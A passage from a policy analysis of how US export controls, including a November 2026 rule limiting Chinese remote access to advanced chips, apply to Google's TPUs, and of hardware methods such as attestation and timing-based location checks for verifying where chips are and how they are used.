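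When a company uses its own chips for its own work, as Meta does, there is no separate provider to check the developer for the regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that large owners should not escape oversight by describing their use as internal. To oversee them, the government would have to rely on their own reports or send inspectors. The same is true of Google when it trains Gemini, because the company that would do the checking is also the developer.

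When another cloud company rents out TPUs, its customer might rent them out again, making the chain even longer. Dina reports that Tencent's cloud business could later rent out the computing power it leases from Oracle. Tencent would then know its customers, but Oracle might not know who was using its chips.

The rule proposed in 2024 would address part of this problem by extending identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. A foreign neocloud that bought TPUs and rented them out would probably fall outside the rule, since it would be selling its own service and not reselling Google's. To know who used those chips, Google would have to make customer checks a condition of the sale and then audit the buyer.

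## The text of US export controls, applied to TPUs

US export controls set performance limits, and every chip above those limits faces the same requirements, whoever designed it. A foreign neocloud might therefore need a US export license to buy TPUs, and a cloud company might need one to rent them to Chinese customers abroad.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, on which entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Since late 2023, the main measure in 3A090 has been total processing performance (TPP):

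TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, which are what a TPU's matrix unit performs. The formula includes a 2 because each one counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers' advertised speeds normally count both already, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length.

For example, Ironwood can perform 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 4,614 × 8 = 36,912. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so 2,307 × 16 gives the same score. If a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest one counts.

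The speed used to calculate TPP must also be the chip's speed on ordinary matrices. Nvidia advertises the H100 at up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but the chip reaches that speed only by skipping zeros in specially prepared matrices. Its speed on ordinary matrices is half that, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could replace one large controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones. A second category, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat below these limits, with either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

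| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 275 | 16 | 4,400 | 1,200 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 16 | 7,344 | 2,765 |
| TPU v6e | 918 | 16 | 14,688 | 1,640 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Ironwood | 4,614 | 8 | 36,912 | 7,380 |
| TPU 8i | 10,100 | 4 | 40,400 | 8,601 |
| TPU 8t | 12,600 | 4 | 50,400 | 6,528 |

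All of these chips fall in the strictest category. TPU v4 has a TPP below 4,800, but it still qualifies because its area is less than 600 square millimeters, which puts its density above 7.3. Google's 2017 training chip has a TPP of 736, which is too low for any part of the entry that covers processors.

Published descriptions of TPU 8i differ on the number format used to measure its peak speed. Gupta and Mugazambi list the 10,100 trillion operations per second as 4-bit, which gives a TPP of 40,400. If they were 8-bit operations, the TPP would be 80,800. Both figures are far above the limit, but the difference would affect how many of these chips a provider could rent out under the newest rule.

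TSMC makes TPUs in Taiwan, so a TPU can reach a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still applies to it because the foreign direct product rule extends export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. For advanced chips, the rule applies whatever the destination, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that worldwide scope in its latest revision.

### Which TPUs could Google sell to China?

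Exporting any chip in the table to China requires a license. BIS used to review license applications with a presumption of denial. In January 2026 it began reviewing them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has a higher memory bandwidth, 4,800 gigabytes per second.

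TPU v4, v5p and v6e are also within both limits, while Ironwood and both eighth-generation chips are not. TPU 8t exceeds the bandwidth limit by less than half a percent, but its TPP is 2.4 times the limit. The newest TPU that could qualify is therefore v6e. Its TPP is close to the H200's, but its memory bandwidth is only about a third as high. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a trained language model runs, so a Chinese buyer who could get H200s would have little reason to prefer v6e.

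The chip must also be commercially available in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test it. Exports to China must not cause US shortages, and shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what the company sells to customers in the United States.

Google might fail this last condition because it kept its v6e chips and rented them out. If renting does not count as selling, Google has sold no v6e chips in the US and so could send none to China. Google could ask BIS to count rentals, or it could start selling old chips in the US, but it is not known to have applied for a license. The January terms have helped Nvidia more, because it already sold a chip of the right speed in large numbers.

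### The new limit on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips that they could not buy. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations. BIS confirmed this position in 2014.

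BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows the gap. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, but BIS is accepting comments through January 19, 2027, and may revise it. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

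A company now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Tencent counts too. Companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo face the same limit. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so the rule is not a ban.

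The November rule applies the same ownership test to renting chips that an older rule applies to selling them. Chinese-owned companies outside China already needed a license to receive these chips, and BIS issued guidance on such subsidiaries in May 2026.

The number of chips that adds up to 12 million TPP depends on the model.

| Chip | Chips that make up about 12 million TPP | Chips in a full pod | TPP of a full pod, compared with the limit |
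|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 1,634 | 8,960 | 5.5 times |
| TPU v6e | 817 | 256 | 0.3 times |
| Nvidia H100 | 758 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Ironwood | 325 | 9,216 | 28 times |
| TPU 8i | 297 | 1,152 | 3.9 times |
| TPU 8t | 238 | 9,600 | 40 times |

Only the chips that Chinese customers use count toward the limit, so Google could rent them a small slice of a large pod. Large slices of a training pod come in blocks of 64 chips. Three blocks of TPU 8t have a combined TPP of about 9.7 million, within the limit, but four have about 12.9 million, which exceeds it.

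The rentals that prompted the rule far exceeded its limit. ByteDance's 2,304 B200 chips in Norway come to about seven times the limit, and Tencent's deal was much larger.

With 12 million TPP, a customer can run at most about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second, on any chip. Even at full speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, would take more than four years, or about two years with 8-bit numbers, which is too slow for training a leading model.

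Smaller training runs remain feasible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which do this arithmetic as fast as H100s. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months. At the new limit, the same run would take about five months. The rule therefore makes it much harder to train the largest models on rented chips, but still allows the training of models that would have been impressive two years ago.

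### When several data centers count as one

A provider might try to stay under the limit by giving a Chinese customer 700 H100s in each of ten data centers. The rule prevents this if the sites are linked. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Google would find it hard to argue that its sites are separate. It has trained Gemini across more than one data center, and its network can connect over 134,000 TPU 8t chips in a single fabric, according to Gupta and Mugazambi. Its software can combine more than a million TPUs in several locations into one training cluster. Google might therefore have to add up everything it rents to Chinese companies from its sites in the Netherlands, Taiwan and other foreign locations.

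Google could respond by setting aside a few isolated buildings for these customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping their Chinese customers' computing separate. Google would then give up some of the flexibility that makes its network valuable. A neocloud with one building only has to count the chips in it.

The rule is less effective against a customer that splits its work among providers. Ten unrelated neoclouds could each supply 700 H100s without exceeding 12 million TPP, and the customer might then connect the sites over the internet.

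It is also unclear whether chips rented to different customers count together toward the limit. In the preamble, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster describes the test in terms of companies, in the plural. If a data center rents 200 Ironwoods to Tencent and 200 to ByteDance, neither customer exceeds the limit, but together they have about 14.8 million TPP, so a cautious provider would count them together.

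### The exemption for recommender systems

The limit does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos in a social media feed. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI.

This exemption could matter more for TPUs than for most chips. A recommender system stores a list of numbers for each user and each item, and looks up many of these lists for every recommendation. The lookups are scattered through memory, which slows down an ordinary accelerator. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that TPU 8t has a unit for such lookups, the SparseCore. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, so it could have a legitimate use for many more than 238 TPU 8t chips.

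But the same chips can train a language model. A provider that relies on the exemption has to make sure that its customer does not switch to training one, and its usage records can provide evidence of a switch but not proof.

### Services that already existed

BIS gave data centers already over the limit 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is to a company's next shipment of chips, which is serious for any provider that wants to grow.

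The legal basis for acting against existing services is weaker. Many of these data centers received their chips when no license was required, and some operators had relied on BIS's earlier opinions about cloud computing. Morrison Foerster considers several of the rule's claims about past deployments open to challenge. A company with little need for new chips might sue the government.

For chips that arrive after the rule took effect, later changes can also trigger a license requirement. Suppose Oracle imports TPUs into Japan for Japanese customers, then begins renting 1,000 of them to Tencent. Oracle would need a license at that point, even though the original shipment was legal. The obligation also applies to an owner or operator that had no part in the original sale, including one that later acquires TPUs Google sold to someone else.

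### TPUs inside the United States

The rule is unclear about whether it covers chips in American data centers. The control concerns data centers "wherever located", which seems to include American ones. But BIS also describes its target as "overseas" and "foreign" data centers, and its announcement refers to data centers in third countries.

The license requirement covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Under the export regulations, an export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a foreign country. Google does none of these when it installs a TPU in Iowa and rents it to a Chinese company. The words "wherever located" describe the data center and do not make a domestic installation an export.

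Renting TPUs inside the United States therefore appears to need no license under this rule. This is compatible with Wiley's view that the rule narrows the older position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may even legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

The treatment of linked data centers could affect Google in particular. If a site in Iowa is linked to one in the Netherlands, the computing power that Chinese companies use in Iowa might count toward the limit for both. Google would then need a license to send more TPUs to the Netherlands, even if no Chinese company used the Dutch site. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the definition of linked data centers is not limited to foreign sites, but BIS may not have intended this result.

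Other rules still apply to TPUs that stay in the United States. American companies may not knowingly support weapons of mass destruction programs or foreign military intelligence in certain countries, and providing computing power could count as support. These prohibitions depend on the purpose of the work, which is harder for a cloud provider to discover than the customer's nationality.

The gap is large, because Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. It is less dangerous than the gap abroad in one respect, since US officials can inspect a domestic data center or order its operator to stop, though they would need a power other than export controls to do so. Nanos and colleagues list the Remote Access Security Act among the bills that may follow. It would let BIS control remote access itself, so BIS could require a license even when no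 one moves a chip.

### Five more countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule restores the earlier license requirements for many countries in the Middle East and elsewhere, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

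Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license for the five countries. In exchange, BIS requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Google, Meta and Oracle can therefore keep sending TPUs to their own data centers in Singapore. A Malaysian neocloud needs a license to buy TPUs, and a British company such as Nscale needs one to install them in Indonesia.

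This exclusion does not lift the limit on remote access. For example, a thousand Ironwoods would have a combined TPP of about 37 million, three times the limit.

| Transaction | Is a license necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google sends TPUs to its own data center in Singapore to run Gemini for local users | No, with monthly reports | Google is an American company |
| A Malaysian company buys TPUs from Google | Yes | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
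| Google sends TPUs to Singapore in order to rent 1,000 Ironwoods to Tencent | Yes | The rental exceeds the limit on remote access |
| Google sells TPUs to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Yes | The buyer's parent is in China |
| A Dutch company buys TPUs to use in the Netherlands for its own research | No | Neither the country nor the use triggers a requirement |
| Google rents Tencent 1,000 Ironwoods that are already in Iowa | Apparently not | No chip leaves the United States |

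Google's sales of Gemini to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent do not fit neatly in the last column. These customers do not rent chips, but their requests use computing power. In the preamble, BIS refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which could include such a service. But the rule's stated purpose is to prevent Chinese companies from training and running advanced models of their own, which suggests that the rule does not cover using Google's. If BIS adopted the broader reading, Google would have to estimate how many TPUs each customer's requests used, because different customers' requests share the same chips.

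### The check at the factory

A chip designer that sends its plans to TSMC could misrepresent what the chip is for. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this risk by requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip belonged in 3A090.a and was meant for data centers unless they could show otherwise. The presumption did not apply to chips from designers that BIS had approved, a list that initially included Nvidia, Google's parent company Alphabet, Broadcom and MediaTek. For other designers' chips, a manufacturer could overcome the presumption in a few ways, such as by confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

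The November rule leaves fewer of these options for designers that are based in, or have parent companies in, places where advanced chips require a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects both chip factories and the companies that package and test the chips. The rule has little direct effect on TPUs or Nvidia's GPUs, since their designers are American or Taiwanese and nobody disputes that the chips are powerful accelerators.

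The presumption makes the designs stolen from Google less useful. If a startup in Shanghai turned Linwei Ding's files into a working chip design and sent it to TSMC, TSMC would have to treat the chip as a controlled accelerator. A Malaysian front company would now face much the same obstacle. The startup could still use Chinese factories, but they are less advanced and already have more orders than they can fill.

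### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated Google and Nvidia

The current rules treat chip designers alike, but the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have favored companies that operate their own chips. It would have required a license to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for 18 close partners of the United States. Most other countries would have each received a quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s or 16,000 TPU 8t chips.

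Large, trusted cloud companies from the United States and its close partners could apply for a status that exempted their data centers from these quotas. They had to meet security standards and could put no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

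Google was well placed to qualify. At the end of 2025 it owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Seven percent of that would have been 350,000 in one country, seven times that country's quota for everyone else. Nvidia designs chips but operates relatively few of them, so it would have depended on its customers' status. It could have sold to Microsoft or Amazon for data centers abroad, but its sales to a local company in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia would normally have counted against that country's quota.

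The rule treated operators and sellers differently, whether the chips were TPUs or GPUs. Microsoft could have used the same privilege to install Nvidia chips. If Google had sold TPUs to a Malaysian neocloud, they would have counted against Malaysia's quota, just as Nvidia's chips would have. The rule would therefore have given Google a reason to keep its TPUs and rent them out, just as it was starting to consider selling them.

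The rule would also have applied to Google as a model developer. It created an entry, 4E091, for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed models. Google would have needed permission to store such weights in some countries, regardless of which chips it used there.

None of this took effect in practice, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights. The remaining provisions are mainly technical, such as an exception that lets companies send chips abroad for manufacturing steps.

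### What a second point of leverage means in law

The US government has had authority over TPUs for years. TPU v4 and every later data center generation fall within 3A090, and would even if Google had no outside customers. BIS gains no new power over either company as Google takes market share from Nvidia. A buyer that BIS has refused a license for Nvidia's chips can't get around the refusal by ordering TPUs, because the same rule covers both. The growth of TPUs does preserve the reach of US law, which would shrink if buyers went to a Chinese designer such as Huawei instead.

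The stronger legal argument for TPUs concerns what Google knows. The limit on remote access applies only if the company that ships the chips has "knowledge" of how the data center will use them. When Nvidia chips pass through a server maker to a neocloud, the neocloud knows who rents them, but the companies that supplied it may not. BIS requires those suppliers to investigate their customers and heed warning signs, but proving what they knew takes work. When Google ships a TPU to its own data center and rents it to Tencent, Google is both the exporter and the cloud provider, so it can't plausibly say that it didn't know how the chip would be used.

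A sale removes this advantage. If Google delivers TPUs to Oracle in Japan, Google is in Nvidia's current position. Oracle becomes responsible for obtaining a license if it rents the chips to Chinese companies, as it already is for its Nvidia chips. BIS may find it easier to deal with one operator of both kinds of chip than with Google and Oracle separately.

BIS can also act against a single company by telling it in a letter that a particular product needs a license, without writing a rule for the whole industry. It did this in April 2025 with Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay under the limits for China. A second supplier makes such a step less harmful to American developers, but it also makes the power easier to misuse, since a letter to one company can lead its customers to switch to the other. Officials who want to avoid that will write a general rule instead, which gives Google and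 Nvidia the same obligations.

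## Engineering evidence: what TPU systems can prove about location and use

After Google sells a TPU, it may no longer know where the chip is or who is using it, and US export rules depend heavily on what suppliers know. Hardware could fill some of that gap if it could provide evidence of a chip's identity, location and use that the owner can't fake. Engineers have made the most progress on identity and the least on use. For now, outsiders can check more about Nvidia's chips than about TPUs.

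### How a chip identifies itself

Google and Nvidia both use attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about itself. The process has four steps.

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into the chip and keeps a record of the matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't forge them.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter computes a digital fingerprint of the next piece of software before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it, and so on. Engineers call this measured boot.
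3. A verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the software fingerprints. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's record and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

If the report passes, it shows the verifier that a genuine chip started with approved software, but not where the chip is, who is using it or what data it is processing.

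Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes two security components, Titan and Caliptra. Titan is a separate chip on the motherboard that protects the host computer's startup. Caliptra is circuitry inside the processor package, and Google Cloud lists TPUs among the processors whose firmware it covers. Someone with access to the motherboard can tamper with the wires leading to a separate security chip, but circuitry inside the package is harder to reach. Caliptra's design is also open source, so outsiders can study it, but they would still have to check that the finished chip matches the design.

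Older TPUs may lack these protections. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that Google extended its security architecture to TPUs with the sixth generation, TPU v6e. It describes a service that runs Gemini models on private data from people's phones. In that service, Google's systems check each TPU's report against Google's own list.

Customers who rent Nvidia chips from Google can have another company help verify the hardware. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Intel can act as an independent verifier for Confidential Space, a Google service in which organizations pool data without showing it to each other. But Intel checks only its own processor and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's verification service, so someone who distrusts Nvidia gains little assurance about the GPU. Intel also can't issue a result if Nvidia's service is unavailable.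 Still, Nvidia vouches for the GPU and Google operates it, whereas Google does both for the TPUs in its own data centers.

### Timing a reply to find a chip

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a query to a chip and receives a signed reply 5 milliseconds later. The signal traveled at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The check therefore rules out Guangzhou, but not Kuala Lumpur, which is about 300 kilometers away.

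The true distance is usually much shorter than the calculated limit, because cables bend and equipment takes time to respond. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply adds 100 kilometers to the limit. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by using a faster connection. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a radio link would raise the limit in the example to 750 kilometers. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it has moved.

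Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested location checks on rented Nvidia chips. They used 169 internet probes around the world to time replies from a machine with a B200 chip and discarded one probe whose registered location was physically impossible. The rest placed the machine within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. For an older V100 chip, the margin was 270 kilometers because the nearest reliable probe was farther away. A cruder test with 30 reference points could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine said to be in Sofia.

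Accuracy therefore depends largely on having trusted servers nearby. The decoys were also easy cases, since most were thousands of kilometers from the true site. Hong Kong and Shenzhen border each other, so even a margin of 44 kilometers would be too wide to distinguish between them.

Alpay and Alpay identified each GPU without using its secret keys, by measuring how long its processing units took to reach different parts of memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use, and it distinguished two different Blackwell models perfectly. They did not test whether it can distinguish two chips of the same model, though earlier research suggests that this is possible.

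The probes timed replies from the host computer's network connection, while a separate program identified the GPU. A dishonest provider might therefore answer the probes from a permitted site and run the program on a GPU somewhere else. A chip that signs the timed reply with its own key would prevent this, as long as nobody can extract the key.

The network half of this test should work just as well on a TPU's host computer. The other half relies on Nvidia's programming tools, so someone would have to develop a new version for TPUs, although a TPU with a secure key would not need this half. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a location check requires only that a device can reliably attest to its identity. TPUs since v6e appear to have the hardware for such attestation, but it is unclear whether Google has built a location check that uses it.

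The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software uses the confidential computing features of Nvidia's chips and works first on the Blackwell generation. Customers install it themselves, and Nvidia calls it optional. It could help an honest cloud company notice missing chips, but a smuggler would not install it unless a law or contract required it.

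### From a location check to an enforcement system

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by Avellar and Grunewald (2026), looks for checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. They rate timing checks as highly effective and not invasive, though nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. The main weakness of these checks is that a chip can't reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse.

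Chips that smugglers divert before installation would therefore never send a report. To notice that reports are missing, officials need a list of the chips that should be sending them, and BIS usually doesn't have one. Its records show what companies shipped, not what each data center holds now, and most buyers have no duty to send BIS an inventory.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking customers to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. If a tenth of a customer's chips are missing, a random request for 30 of them has a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). The method works equally well for TPUs and Nvidia chips because it doesn't depend on their electronics. It requires the seller to record serial numbers and the customer to stop some of its work.

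*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists several unsolved problems with location checks, including false alarms, attacks on the timing servers, and data centers that stay off the internet for security. If a daily check of a million chips wrongly flagged one in 10,000, investigators would face 100 false alarms a day. Four Ironwood TPUs share a host computer, so checking hosts instead of chips would cut that to 25, but it would miss chips removed from their hosts.

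Google already knows where the TPUs in its own buildings are, but a location check could help it convince a foreign government or a treaty inspector. Google and US officials could also use a check to learn whether the TPUs that Google sells are still where the buyer said they would be.

### What an operator can infer about use

Cloud providers can already use their billing records to calculate an upper limit on how much computation a customer did. An operator can look at power use and network traffic to learn what kind of work it was. Training tends to draw high, steady power for weeks, while the power used by a service that answers users' questions rises and falls with demand.

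These signals are clearest for very large jobs. Ansari notes that training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, too little to notice on the electricity meter of a gigawatt site. A job on 10,000 Ironwoods would draw about 17 megawatts, including the surrounding equipment, and would be much easier to notice. Even then, no one could tell from the meter whether the job was AI training or something else, such as a climate simulation.

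When Google operates the TPUs itself, it also knows exactly how many chips are wired together as one machine, because its optical switches connect the racks that a job will use. Several thousand connected chips suggest training, though running the largest models for users also takes many chips.

Ansari rates the main methods by how soon they could be used. "Near-term" means that a method needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

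| Method | Ansari's rating | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Deployable now | They cover one provider and leave out privately held chips |
| Software that identifies the type of job | Deployable now with cooperative customers; near-term with others | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for finding large sites; near-term for identifying AI work | No published study gives its rate of false alarms |
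| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Counting operations inside the chip would be the most direct method, and Ansari compares three designs. One scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop it when a usage allowance runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. This is easier to protect but might slow the chip down, and nobody has measured by how much. The cheapest design reuses the H100's existing performance counters, which Nvidia built for finding faults. Ansari considers this design the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

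TPUs might make operations easier to count because their compiler plans most of a program's work before it runs. An inspector with the compiled program could calculate roughly how many operations each step will take, but would still have to confirm that the chip ran that program, and how many times.

Auditors can also work from the provider's records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer, and rate the method's effectiveness as medium. Such audits could help check compliance with the limit BIS set in November 2026 on how much computing power data centers can provide to Chinese companies. They need no new hardware, so they would work for both TPUs and Nvidia chips.

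### Checking what a developer declares

A developer can also declare what it did and let inspectors test the declaration. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, each of which inspectors could use for this.

| Source of evidence | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Most detailed view of the work | The chip's supplier may be untrustworthy |
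| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Ready to use | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Ready to use | Staff may lie convincingly |
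| National intelligence | A government can act alone | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

Inspectors would combine the sensors with partial reruns of the training. The developer saves its data, code and snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors pick some segments at random, repeat them in a data center that both sides trust, and compare the results. The sensor readings help them judge whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. Repeating 1 percent of a 10,000-chip training run would take 100 chips running for as long as the original run.

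The trusted data center would probably need both TPUs and Nvidia chips. Different chips round numbers differently, and over many steps the differences can make an honest declaration look false when the work is rerun on another kind of chip. Until 2026, every TPU was in a data center that Google controlled, so a rival government could hardly have accepted a rerun on one. Google's sales make it possible to install TPUs at a neutral site.

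Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about a simpler method, limiting how fast data can enter or leave a group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections internally but a slow one to the outside. It could still run a model that answers questions in text, but could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the outside connection carries 10 megabytes, or about 2 million words, per second. A model with 100 billion parameters produces about 200 gigabytes of updates at each training step, which would take 5.6 hours to send. Sending the updates for ten thousand steps would take more than six years. Compressing them a hundredfold would cut that to 23 days, so inspectors would have to account for such techniques when setting the limit.

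Two TPU racks hold exactly 128 chips. Inspectors could disconnect the racks' optical links and limit the host computers' ordinary network connections, then make sure nobody reversed either change. Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor modifications for this method. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most of the technical methods until research advances substantially. They consider whistleblower programs and interviews closer to ready.

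### Confidential computing hides the work

Confidential computing limits some of these methods. An ordinary cloud provider could inspect the memory of a customer's machine during an investigation, even if it doesn't normally do so. Confidential computing is meant to make that impossible. It protects customers from dishonest employees and hackers, but also removes part of what makes Google-operated TPUs easy to oversee.

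Private AI Compute applies this to Google's own service. A phone encrypts a request and sends it through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Google. Servers with AMD processors receive the request inside an enclave, an area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. They pass it to a TPU server that blocks all administrator logins, and the system discards the data when the session ends. Google knows what program is running because it chooses the model and the software, but it doesn't know who sent the request or what it says.

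TPU 8tx extends the protection to customers' own models. It is for companies and governments that handle sensitive data. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that it has a secure enclave built into the hardware. According to TechRadar, the AMD host checks each TPU's identity and security settings before letting it access protected memory. Data stays encrypted in the host's memory and on its way to the TPU. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, says customers need their data to stay private "even from the underlying infrastructure" (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*).

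Customers can use TPU 8tx for more than running finished models. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists small-scale training among the chip's purposes, and TechRadar mentions distillation. Google might therefore be unable to tell whether a customer was training a model.

Under confidential computing, Google would still have its billing records and could measure the racks' power use and encrypted traffic. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), an audit by the security company NCC Group, found that an observer can use that service's encrypted messages to work out the length of each request and answer. Limits on the amount of computing power would therefore remain fairly enforceable.

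Confidential computing would make rules about purpose harder to enforce, and the effect would be larger than for other rules. A provider relying on BIS's exemption for recommender systems might suspect that a customer has started training a language model. On ordinary machines, it could ask to inspect the job, or look for itself if the contract allowed, but on confidential ones it would have only the customer's word and indirect evidence such as power use.

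### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Supporters of confidential computing can reply that attestation can prove a chosen fact without revealing anything else. In the recommender example, the provider could require the customer to run a program that can only make recommendations. The chip would sign a report containing the program's fingerprint, and the provider would learn that the approved program was running, but nothing about the users or their videos.

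The same idea works for location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that works out its location by timing its messages to trusted servers, then reports only that it is "in an allowable area". A similar device could report that a customer had stayed below a computing limit without revealing how far below.

But a fingerprint is informative only if someone has examined the program it identifies. That is practical for a fixed program that does one job. A general tool such as PyTorch can train almost any model, so proving that a customer is running PyTorch reveals little about what the customer is doing. The customers most interested in TPU 8tx want to adapt and train their own models, so they need flexible tools. According to Baker and colleagues, checking such work reliably, even when a developer tries to disguise it, is an unsolved research problem.

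| Fact to prove | Nvidia chips | TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine and started approved software | Cloud customers can check, but depend on Nvidia's verification service | Google checks for Private AI Compute; key details of TPU 8tx are unpublished |
| The chip is in a permitted area | Nvidia has optional software that estimates location | TPUs since v6e appear to have the necessary identity hardware, but a working check is not publicly known |
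| Only an approved program is running | Possible for fixed programs | Private AI Compute does this, with Google approving the programs |
| Total computation is below a limit | Needs research | Needs research |

Outsiders still have to take much about Private AI Compute on trust. Google publishes fingerprints of the programs it uses, but as of November 2025 it had only announced plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The NCC Group audit found strong protection against individual employees who misuse their access, but concluded that Google as a whole could still extract users' data, for example by having its central control system approve a modified server.

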